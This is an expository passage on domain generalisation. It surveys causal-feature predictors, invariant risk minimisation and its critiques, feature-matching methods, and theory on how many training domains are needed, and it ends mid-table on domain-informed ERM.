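If causes give stable predictions, a model that uses only causal features should do relatively well in new domains. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The domains included regions, schools and groups of people.

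They used published research and expert advice to sort the features by causal role. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the label and it was hard to argue that the label influenced the feature. A wider set, "arguably causal", added features that plausibly influenced the label and features that might both influence it and be influenced by it. Anti-causal features were effects of the label. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal.

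Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate, or within error bars of the most accurate, both in and out of domain. Models with arguably causal features came second, and models with causal features came last. Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains, except in one task where the model always predicted the more common label.

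Nastl and Hardt show the accuracies for each task only in plots, but *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) sorts features the same way and gives averages over several of the same tasks.

| Features | XGBoost, in domain | XGBoost, out of domain | Neural network, out of domain | Group DRO, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
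| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 73.3% | 72.3% |

For XGBoost, using all the features instead of the causal ones adds about 4 points in domain and 7 points out of domain. Using all the features instead of the arguably causal ones adds only 0.3 points out of domain, and for the other two methods the arguably causal features do better. Reddy and colleagues used random settings instead of tuning each model, so these numbers are a rough guide to the size of the effects.

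The narrow causal sets were often tiny, so their poor results may have little to do with stability. One hospital task had 7,491 features, of which only five counted as causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The arguably causal features are a better test of the theory because they are more likely to include all the recorded causes. With this set, dropping the remaining features brought no clear benefit.

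Several further checks support that conclusion:

- Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy out of domain in all five tasks that had them.
- Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of six tasks.
- Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, which learn invariant features from raw data, never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.
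- In 14 tasks, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features. Only in one task, predicting whether students answer questions correctly, did any subset clearly beat the full set. The subsets that did so all left out the skill being tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of extra features to hidden confounders that differ between domains. State economic policy, for instance, may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. A non-causal feature can then improve prediction by serving as a proxy for the confounder. In the anchor example, suppose the data also include Z = H + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and Z has no effect on Y. When H rises by 2, the risk is 5 for least squares on X and Z, 10.3 for least squares on X alone, and 21 for the causal predictor.

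### Did the causes stay stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the features labelled causal were not stable. They examined the prediction of income, public health coverage and voting, three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and all-feature models. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains.

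Many causal and arguably causal features changed the most, including birthplace and race in the income task and age in the health coverage task. Many of the other features barely changed, so models with all the features could use stable information that the causal models lacked. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or missed hidden confounders.

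A third possibility is that the causal features had a stable relation to the label as a set, even if some were unstable individually. In the dust example, more smoking at the second hospital would change the relation between exposure and lung damage, even if a model using both exposure and smoking worked equally well in both hospitals. Because the plots show one feature at a time, they show that many individual non-causal features were stable, but not whether the causal features were unstable as a set.

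Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, a and b are fixed coefficients, and s is 1 in training. They compared linear regression on x alone with regression on x and r. Regression on x and r predicted better when s was still 1 in test, but regression on x alone predicted better when s changed to −1. As an example, the risks below assume that r is a single feature with variance 1, independent of x, and that b and the noise variance are both 1.

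| Test condition | All features | x alone |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s = −1 | 5 | 2 |

Like the dust example, the simulation shows that dropping a feature helps if its relation to the label reverses. It doesn't show that real features reverse in this way. It is also not a clean test of causality, because if the equation is read as a structural model, r is a direct cause of y, and flipping s changes the label's own mechanism. The unchanged coefficient on x protects the smaller model.

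The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict causal theory, but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Their results establish that sorting features by causal role, even carefully, was not a useful way to improve accuracy on these tasks. Machlanski and colleagues give a plausible reason why it did not help on three of the tasks. Neither paper can show how causal models would compare under a shift that makes the non-causal features much less useful for prediction, because neither tests such a shift.

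Nastl and Hardt mention a case where such a shift would matter. Researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could safely be treated at home. In the records, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, but only because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. A model that learned this pattern could recommend sending asthma patients home, without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

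## Learning an invariant representation

Causal prediction starts from a list of features that might be causes, but a photograph contains only pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network learns to classify landscapes and fails to recognise cows on a beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is visibly unstable, but pooling the photographs discards this information.

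Arjovsky and colleagues propose learning a representation Φ(x), a summary of the input that has the same relation to the label in every training domain. For the usual losses, this means that the average label among inputs with Φ(x) = h is the same in every training domain, for any value h that the domains share. They hope Φ will recover something like the label's causes, whose relation to the label should also hold in new domains.

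### Invariant risk minimisation

The predictor now has two parts, the representation Φ and a classifier w that turns Φ(x) into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses both to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), such that w has the lowest possible risk on top of Φ in every training domain e,

where Rₑ is the risk in domain e. A classifier that sees the landscape should trust it more in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass, so no single w is best in both countries and the constraint excludes such a Φ. Minimising the sum of risks excludes useless representations, such as a constant.

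This is a two-level problem, because checking one Φ means finding the best classifier for it in every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1, so that Φ(x) is itself the prediction, and turns the constraint into a penalty. It minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if no small rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in that domain. For squared loss, the slope is 2Eₑ[Φ(x)(Φ(x) − y)]. Setting λ to zero gives ERM, and a larger λ puts more weight on invariance.

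In the dust example, exposure causes lung damage, and damage determines the sedative dose according to a prescribing policy c. Suppose two training hospitals of equal size have c = 1 and c = 0.5. ERM on the pooled data gives the predictor 2/3 × exposure + 4/9 × dose, which has a risk of 0.52 in the first hospital and 0.81 in the second. Its predictions vary slightly too much in the first hospital (slope 0.15) and slightly too little in the second (slope −0.15). The predictor that uses exposure alone has a higher risk, 1 in both hospitals, but its slopes are zero. Its IRMv1 objective is lower than that of the ERM predictor once λ exceeds about 15.

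### The Coloured MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified set of handwritten digits, called Coloured MNIST. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They built each domain in three steps:

1. Give each image a label of 0 or 1 according to its digit.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random, so that even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

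A rule that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% in test. The next table compares these figures with the results for trained networks, averaged over ten runs.

| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, in theory | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only, in theory | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

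IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in test, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. In simulated linear regressions with three training domains, IRM also estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction.

However, the comparison on Coloured MNIST gave IRM an advantage. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using accuracy in all three domains, including the test domain, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random and trained with squared loss, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But if they had selected an IRMv1 network using only the training domains, it would have done notably worse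 in the test domain than predicting zero for every image.

### Too few domains

IRM can find the wrong relation even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because a spurious relation may happen to be the same in every training domain. For linear regression, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if there are enough training domains and they differ enough, invariance across them extends to all domains. With d inputs and a one-dimensional Φ, the result requires about 2d − 1 training domains, and fewer if Φ has more dimensions.

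With two inputs, that means three domains. The dust example shows what can go wrong with only two. Where c = 1, the regression slope of damage on dose is 2/3. Where c = 0.5, damage has less effect on the dose, but doses also vary less, and the slope is again 2/3. The predictor 2/3 × dose therefore satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, although it ignores exposure. Its average risk over the two hospitals is 1, the same as for exposure alone, so IRM's objective does not favour the cause. At a hospital with c = −1, the dose predictor's risk is 6. A third training hospital with any other policy would rule this predictor out.

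Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for the number of domains IRM needs to exclude spurious features in a classification model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. The invariant features are normally distributed around a mean of y times a vector that is the same in every domain. The spurious features have a mean of y times a vector that changes from domain to domain. If there are more domains than spurious dimensions, IRM's solution uses only the invariant features, barring coincidences. Otherwise, it also uses spurious features, as long as the spurious means are linearly independent.

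Suppose there are two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1, and two hospitals. In hospital A, the first feature has mean 2y and the second has mean 0. In hospital B, both have mean y. Each feature's relationship to the label differs between the hospitals, but the sum of the features has mean 2y and variance 2 in both. IRM can therefore keep the sum, and it will, because using the sum lowers the risk. At a new hospital where the first feature has mean −2y and the second has mean 0, the sum points to the wrong label.

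Each domain adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must solve to satisfy the invariance constraint, and each spurious dimension adds one unknown. A solution exists as long as the equations don't outnumber the unknowns. For images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more spurious dimensions than domains. They also show that when there are too few domains, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, if the combination is informative enough.

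### A near-solution that behaves like ERM

Neural networks are nonlinear, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not extend their theorem to that case. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a nonlinear representation can come very close to satisfying the IRM objective without being of any use on shifted data. They construct it as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of each training domain's spurious features, for each label, large enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
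2. Inside the balls, let Φ return only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, let Φ return all the features, and classify as ERM would.

This predictor is identical to the best invariant one on almost all the training data. The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions. With 100 dimensions and one choice of radius, that share is at most about 4 in a million. The penalty shrinks even faster, roughly with the square of the share, so no realistic sample would reveal the difference.

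If a test domain's spurious features are centred far from all the training centres, the domain lies almost entirely outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM there. If the relation between those features and the label is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies nearly every example.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but does not show that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. Still, the objective does almost nothing to rule out this predictor, so if a network does not learn it, the reason is the network's inductive bias.

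### What the practical penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem in domains that overlap completely. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour, with a label of +1 or −1. In their main example, the digit bit matches the label 90% of the time in every domain. The colour bit matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.

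The full two-level version of IRM correctly ignores the colour and predicts 0.8 or −0.8 according to the digit. IRMv1 with a very strong penalty does not make the correct predictions. The next table compares IRMv1's predictions with the true average label in each training domain.

| Cues | Average label, colour agrees 80% | Average label, colour agrees 75% | IRMv1 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour both indicate +1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
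| Digit indicates +1, colour −1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Invariance requires each prediction to equal the average label of the inputs that receive it, in both domains. The penalty depends on only one number per domain, the average of Φ(x)(Φ(x) − y). The prediction is too high where the cues agree and too low where they disagree, and these errors cancel in that average in both domains. The penalty is therefore zero even though the predictor uses colour.

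At test time, its loss (half the squared error) is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the digit-only predictor. Raising λ increases the loss here, because it moves the solution away from ERM and towards heavier use of colour. Adding any number of training domains in which colour agrees more than 72% of the time changes nothing. All three predictors still classify by the digit, so the extra loss comes from the model's confidence and not its accuracy. In neural networks trained on a matching version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did not do clearly worse.

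Sampling error can also make IRM fail. Suppose the digit agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time in three training domains, while colour agrees 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Both versions of IRM then learn to rely on the digit. Kamath and colleagues changed these figures by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error could, and only the predictor that always outputs zero still satisfied the scalar constraint exactly. A moderate λ tolerates some noise, but λ would have to grow at a suitable rate with the sample size, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

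They also have a more encouraging result for the full two-level version. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, and the domains differ through parameters that change the probabilities very smoothly (analytically), almost any two domains are enough to identify the invariant predictors. Even then, IRM can select a poor one. In one of their examples, two predictors are invariant, but the one with the lower loss in the training domains has the higher worst-case loss in other domains.

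### Equalising the risks

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) replaces IRM's penalty with a simpler one, the variance of the risks across training domains. As Zhao explains, this discourages solutions that do well in one domain only by failing in another. In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the training domains, with a variance of 0.0025, while the digit rule has an error rate of 25% in both. The colour rule's average error is 10 percentage points lower, so the digit rule achieves a lower penalised objective only when the variance is given a weight of more than 40.

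The V-REx penalty assumes that a good predictor is equally accurate everywhere, which is often false. If one hospital measures lung damage with a noisier instrument, predictions based on exposure have a higher error there, and V-REx penalises them even though the relation between exposure and damage has not changed. IRM allows for differences in noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their negative results to V-REx.

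Cheng et al. (2026) remark in passing in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that V-REx is more stable than IRM in practice. The evidence on Coloured MNIST is mixed. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) slowly raised the penalty to a very high value and found that V-REx, like most of the methods they compared, came close to what its criterion can achieve in theory. In Zheng and Teng's experiment in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026), V-REx reached 28.0% on the unseen domain and ERM 28.3%. The strength of the penalty may explain why the two studies' results differ.

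### Matching feature distributions

An older approach ignores the labels and makes the distribution of Φ(x) the same in every domain. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this by training a second network to guess the domain from Φ(x), while training Φ to make the domain impossible to guess. CORAL instead penalises differences between domains in the covariances of the features and, in some versions, their means.

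If Φ(x) has the same distribution in two domains, so do the predictions. This forces errors when the label proportions differ. Arjovsky and colleagues consider one domain with 50% positive labels and another with 90%. A classifier that is perfect in the first calls half of all examples positive, so in the second it must miss at least 40% of them. Its accuracy there is at most 60%, whereas a classifier trained only on the first domain might have transferred without trouble. (They put the ceiling at 20%, but their numbers give 60%.)

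Matching can also remove a feature the network should use. If one hospital treats more miners than another, dust exposure is distributed differently in the two hospitals, so matching discourages the network from using it. In Coloured MNIST, matching doesn't discourage the network from using colour, the misleading feature, because half the images are red in every domain and the distribution of colour already matches.

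The last term in the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is the lowest total error that any one rule can achieve on both domains. This term depends on the representation, so matching may raise it. Arjovsky and colleagues say that people who use the bound to justify matching often treat the term as a constant.

The exact form of the penalty matters too, according to Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. They analyse a simple model in which the weight on a feature is a product of two parameters, as in a two-layer linear network. Some penalties, including a full version of CORAL, remove a feature completely once their strength exceeds

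(a²/μ − μ)/γ,

where a measures how well the feature predicts the label, γ how much it varies between domains, and μ is the strength of ordinary weight decay. Take μ = 0.1. A shortcut with a = 0.8 and γ = 1 disappears at a strength of 6.3, and a stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 only at 24. Any strength in between keeps the weaker but stable feature and drops the shortcut. If the stable feature were more sensitive to the domain than the shortcut, it could disappear first. Matching covariances alone only shrinks a feature's weight gradually and never brings it to zero. Small networks behaved as predicted in controlled experiments.

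### Which invariance suits which problem

These methods ask for different and sometimes contradictory kinds of invariance. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) works out when each kind is appropriate. The paper assumes that some hidden factor, such as the lighting in a clinic, affects the input but does not cause the label, and that its association with the label varies between domains. The invariant part of the input is whatever this factor does not affect. Only three families of causal structure fit these assumptions, and each implies a different invariance.

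| Causal structure | Example | What the invariant part keeps the same | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Eye disease and a photograph of the retina | Distribution of Φ given the label | Matching within each label |
| Features include causes and effects of the label | Disease and a large set of medical tests | Distribution of the label given Φ | IRM |
| Features influence the label, and a hidden factor also affects it | Text of a product review and whether readers find it helpful | Distribution of Φ | DANN, CORAL |

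The pneumonia example belongs in the first row. Neither reading causes the disease, but a representation can still be invariant within each label. Under label shift, the best diagnosis for a given reading changes, so ordinary IRM usually has no solution. Wang and Veitch show that IRM becomes suitable again if the modeller reweights every domain to the same label proportions. People who use IRM often reweight the domains this way without reporting it, even though it changes which causal structure the method assumes.

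An invariant representation does not always give reliable predictions. In the first row, the risk can rise only to the extent that the label proportions change. In the second, the predictions are reliable. In the third, there is no guarantee, because the relation between the invariant features and the label may differ between domains.

Federici and colleagues tested this kind of claim on three versions of Coloured MNIST. Each image reduces to one of 20 combinations of digit and colour, so they could optimise each invariance both directly and with the usual algorithms.

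- In the original version, both matching within each label and keeping the label's distribution given Φ the same removed the effect of colour.
- When some digits were more common in some domains, only the second of these worked.
- When the label proportions differed between domains, only matching within each label worked.

The algorithms often fell short of the criteria they were meant to implement. IRM's results were far from the best achievable in both modified versions, including the one that suited it. The adversarial method for matching within each label became unstable when label proportions differed. Choosing the right invariance is therefore necessary but not enough, and it depends on causal knowledge that the modeller may not have.

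Wang and Veitch think data augmentation is safer because it does not depend on which structure is correct. Suppose the modeller can change the lighting in every retinal photograph in all the ways it might vary, without altering the blood vessels. Under mild conditions, training on the altered copies then gives the ideal invariant representation in all three cases. In practice, the modeller rarely knows every factor to vary, and some changes alter the label. For instance, changing a bird's colour may turn it into another species.

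### When plain ERM is enough

Zheng and Teng (AAAI 2026) argue that ERM can learn invariant predictions by itself if the training domains differ enough. They trained on two domains of Coloured MNIST, first with colour agreeing with the label 90% and 80% of the time, as in the original, and then 90% and 50%. The next table gives accuracy on the unseen domain, where colour agrees 10% of the time.

| Method | Trained on 90% and 80% | Trained on 90% and 50% |
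|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| P-IRM | 18.4% | 58.5% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

ERM does better in the second case because colour is a weaker cue in the pooled training data. Across the two training domains together, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. The digit agrees 75% of the time in both, so it becomes the stronger cue. Two identical domains with 70% agreement each would give ERM the same pooled distribution, so differences between domains help ERM only if they weaken the shortcut in the pooled data. In the dust example, the policies of two equally large hospitals, c = 1 and c = −1, cancel out, and least squares on the pooled data ignores the dose.

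ERM still relied on colour to some extent. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the test images, its accuracy on the unseen domain changed by 57 points after training on similar domains and by 27 points after training on more different ones. IRM's accuracy changed by about 10 points after training on the more different domains, so the larger difference between training domains helped IRM more than it helped ERM. All their experiments used synthetic data.

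The first column also independently tests IRM on the original problem, and the result is far from the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. A second configuration of IRM reached 42.8%, but its accuracy in the training domains was below 60%. Much of the gap may exist because Arjovsky and colleagues used the test domain to choose settings. P-IRM, a 2023 revision of IRM that requires only partial invariance, scored within about three points of IRM in both columns. This is less than the variation between runs, so the revision made no clear difference on this problem.

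## Counting domains instead of examples

Invariant methods use several training domains to decide which features to trust. Another approach treats the domains themselves as a random sample. Suppose every hospital, past or future, is an independent draw from one distribution over hospitals, written Π. A new hospital then relates to the training hospitals as a new patient relates to the training patients in ordinary learning theory. The classical guarantees therefore apply across hospitals, with the number of hospitals as the sample size.

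Suppose a fixed model misdiagnoses 10% of patients on average, and its error rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across hospitals. The next table shows how precisely different samples estimate that average.

| Hospitals | Patients from each | Total patients | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
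| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.3 |

A hundred times as many patients from the same ten hospitals makes almost no difference, while four times as many hospitals halves the error.

In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) prove a similar result for fitted models. For typical model classes, the average risk of pooled ERM on new domains approaches the best in its class at a rate of 1/√(mn) + 1/√n, where n is the number of training domains and m is the number of examples from each. More examples per domain shrink only the first term. The constants are loose, however. At 95% confidence, one term in their bound on the risk falls to 0.1 only with about 2,000 domains, and with ten domains it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

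The result also affects how to choose a model. Testing on held-out patients from the training hospitals overestimates how well a model will perform at other hospitals, so Li and colleagues recommend validating on hospitals left out of training. They also expect the best model for new hospitals to be simpler than the best model for new patients at the training hospitals, because a model can overfit to the hospitals as well as to the patients.

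### Average error can hide failures

A low average error does not guarantee a low error at any particular hospital. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to bound the error at most hospitals. For the model in the table, which has an average error of 10%, the inequality implies only that the error is at most 32% in at least 95% of hospitals.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give an example in which the model with the lower average error is the wrong choice. One model has an error of 0.3 in every domain, while the other has no errors in half the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.25.

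| Rule | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 everywhere | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 0 in half the domains, 0.5 in the rest | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Pooled ERM selects the second rule, which is no better than chance in half the domains. Someone who wants a usable diagnosis at every hospital would choose the first.

Dwork and colleagues therefore set a different goal. The learner must find a rule f whose error is at most τ in all but a fraction γ of domains:

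Pr over D from Π of [R_D(f) > τ] ≤ γ.

The learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample of training domains and examples. Apart from random sampling, the main assumption is that some rule in the class H has error at most τ − α in every domain that Π can produce. The margin α makes the target slightly easier than what the best rule achieves. The domains need not have anything else in common, so both the inputs and their relation to the label may change.

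### The domain shattering dimension

The number of domains needed depends on a relative of the VC dimension. A class H shatters a set of domains S if, for every subset E of S, it contains a rule h with

- R_D(h) < τ − α for every domain D in E, and
- R_D(h) > τ for every domain D in S but not in E.

The domain shattering dimension, written G here, is the size of the largest set of domains that H shatters. With τ = 30% and α = 10%, for example, H shatters two hospitals if it contains a rule with an error below 20% at both, a rule with an error above 30% at both, and, for each hospital, a rule with an error below 20% there and above 30% at the other. We then can't infer from a rule's success at the first hospital whether it will succeed at the second.

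The dimension depends on the domains as well as the rules. If every rule's error in every domain is within α/2 of its error in one reference domain, G is at most 1, however complex H is.

Dwork and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the rule whose highest error across the training domains is lowest, which is the objective of group DRO with domains as groups. With n training domains, the fraction of domains where this rule's error exceeds τ is at most of order

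(G log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The proof follows the earlier PAC argument, with hospitals in place of patients. Some rule does well everywhere, so the chosen rule has an error below τ − α at every training hospital. A rule that fails at more than a fraction γ of hospitals is unlikely to have an error that low at every training hospital, and the dimension G limits how many patterns of success and failure the rules can produce. For a list of a million rules, the earlier calculation gives about 370 hospitals instead of 370 patients.

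The learner also needs enough patients from each hospital to estimate every rule's error there to within some tolerance ε. That takes on the order of (d + log(n/δ))/ε² patients per hospital, where d is the VC dimension of H, and extra patients beyond that number help little. The best rule's error must be a further 2ε below τ − α.

A lower bound of order (G + log(1/δ))/n nearly matches the upper bound. It comes from a case in which most draws from Π give a domain where every rule is perfect. The remaining draws give one of G rare domains. Each rare domain has two possible versions, and no rule does well on both. A learner that has not seen a rare domain can only guess its version.

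The match is not exact, because the lower bound may require adding a few domains to the original family and applies to a stricter error threshold. With τ = 30% and α = 10%, that threshold must be below about 22%. The dimension is also generally hard to compute, as the VC dimension is, so a hospital network could not easily use these formulas to decide how many members to recruit.

Still, Dwork and colleagues prove that G is at most of order d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, and that some classes reach this limit. Any PAC-learnable class is therefore also learnable across domains, given a fixed margin.

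The factor log(1/α) arises because an error rate is an average, which can rise and fall many times as the rule changes. For example, rules that predict "sick" above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. In a domain whose labels alternate along the line, the error rate goes slightly above and below 30% many times as the threshold moves. Dwork and colleagues build several such domains with different patterns, so that these rules shatter four domains when α is 1% and seven when α is 0.1%.

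Without a margin, the count can become infinite. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) study predictors that may return several possible labels, and call a predictor successful in a domain if it seldom leaves out the true label. With two or more features, linear predictors of this kind can shatter any number of domains. They recover a finite dimension by restricting the domains instead, assuming that the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution whose covariance changes between domains only in scale.

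### When no rule suits every domain

Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), prove a more pessimistic result about average error. They let the learner know each training domain completely, as if it had unlimited examples. For any learner, there is a distribution over domains for which the expected excess error on a new domain is at least

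c × min{ (K − 1)/(nh), √((K − 1)/n) },

where n is the number of training domains, K the number of possible inputs, c a constant, and h between 0 and 1 a lower limit on how consistent the labels are across domains. The theorem assumes that all domains share the same K inputs, that the VC dimension is at least K, and that n is at least the VC dimension. If h = 0, which allows any amount of disagreement, an excess error of ε requires on the order of (K − 1)/ε² domains.

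Suppose patients with a certain pair of readings are always sick at 55% of hospitals and always well at the other 45%. One patient with those readings is enough to tell which group a hospital belongs to, so a thousand more from the same hospital add no information. To find out which outcome is more common across hospitals, the learner has to count hospitals. With 100 hospitals, it picks the wrong outcome about 16% of the time, and with 400, about 2%.

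The two theories fit together because they make different assumptions. Dwork and colleagues assume that some rule does well in every domain. In the 55–45 example, no rule does. If many pairs of readings behave this way independently, some hospital will eventually contradict any given rule on nearly all of them. The number of domains then grows like 1/ε², whereas in the theory of Dwork and colleagues it grows roughly like 1/γ. Ordinary PAC learning has the same split between classes that contain a perfect rule and classes that do not. Tsibulsky and colleagues also get a 1/ε² rate when they estimate the fraction of domains where a predictor fails without assuming that any predictor succeeds everywhere. (The tolerances differ too: ε limits the average excess error in the result of Wang and colleagues, while γ limits how many domains may fail.)

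Wang and colleagues go further and attribute the poor results of existing methods to a shortage of domains. DomainBed's image datasets have at most six domains each. But a worst-case bound cannot explain why a method failed on a particular dataset. The theorem's conditions also do not hold for large networks on these datasets, because their VC dimension far exceeds six.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained on versions of Coloured MNIST in which colour agreed with the label at rates chosen at random between 0 and 100%, and tested at a rate of 50%. As in the original Coloured MNIST, a classifier that identified every digit correctly would score 75%.

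| Training domains | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Every method improved, and ERM nearly reached the ceiling. This setup suits ERM because the effect of colour cancels out in the pooled data once there are enough domains. Each domain also supplied about 7,000 images, so the amount of data grew with the number of domains. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar trend on a synthetic task with two crescent-shaped classes, where test error fell below 10% with 20 training domains and below 5% with more than 50.

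### Why pooled ERM is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that carefully tuned ERM on pooled data matched or beat eight specialised methods. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, offer an explanation based on what a predictor knows about the domain. They compare the lowest average risks that any predictor can achieve in three situations:

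- R_pool, when it sees only the input x;
- R_DI, when it also sees metadata about the domain, such as a hospital's altitude;
- R_full, when it knows exactly which distribution the domain has.

Extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable risk, so R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full.

Sometimes the three are equal. A photograph of a dog and a sketch of a dog should both be labelled "dog", whatever the style of the other images in the domain. If one classifier is the best possible in every domain, it is also the best for the pooled data, and average and worst-case error no longer conflict. ERM with a rich enough hypothesis class and enough data will approach this classifier, and no method can achieve a lower risk in any domain.

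Metadata can still help when the class of rules is restricted. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one input. In the first domain it lies between 0 and 2 and the label changes at 1, while in the second it lies between 4 and 6 and the label changes at 5. No single threshold classifies both domains correctly, and if 60% of examples come from the first domain, the best one misclassifies 20% of all examples. A linear rule that also uses the domain can shift its threshold and make no errors. A more flexible rule can make no errors using the input alone, so the advantage of metadata vanishes as the class grows.

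This explanation covers benchmarks where one classifier is best in every domain, but not Coloured MNIST, where the best use of colour changes from domain to domain. Li and colleagues add that a method can justify a claim to beat ERM by showing a faster rate of convergence, or by proving that its model class can extrapolate to new domains. Such a proof usually requires causal assumptions, which ERM does not need.

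### Telling the model about the domain

Under concept shift, a rule fitted to pooled data can make many more errors than one that uses the domain. Suppose half of all hospitals are at sea level and half at high altitude, and a certain oxygen reading is equally common in both. Among patients with that reading, 90% are sick at sea level and 20% at altitude, which makes 55% overall. The best pooled rule therefore predicts "sick" for all of them and is wrong 45% of the time. A rule that uses altitude predicts "sick" at sea level and "well" at altitude, and is wrong 15% of the time.

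Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this gain. The margin is the difference in probability between the most likely label and the next most likely, given the input and the metadata. The gain is at least half the smallest margin times the probability that two random draws of the metadata for the same input give different most likely labels. In the example, the bound is ½ × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points, and the actual gain is 30 points.

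Domain-informed ERM gives the model metadata about the domain as an extra input during both training and testing. The metadata can be a written description or a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Zhu and colleagues compared it with pooled ERM on two language tasks and one image task.

| Task | Domain | Metadata | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a sentence's sentiment from 1 to 5 | Annotator | Demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
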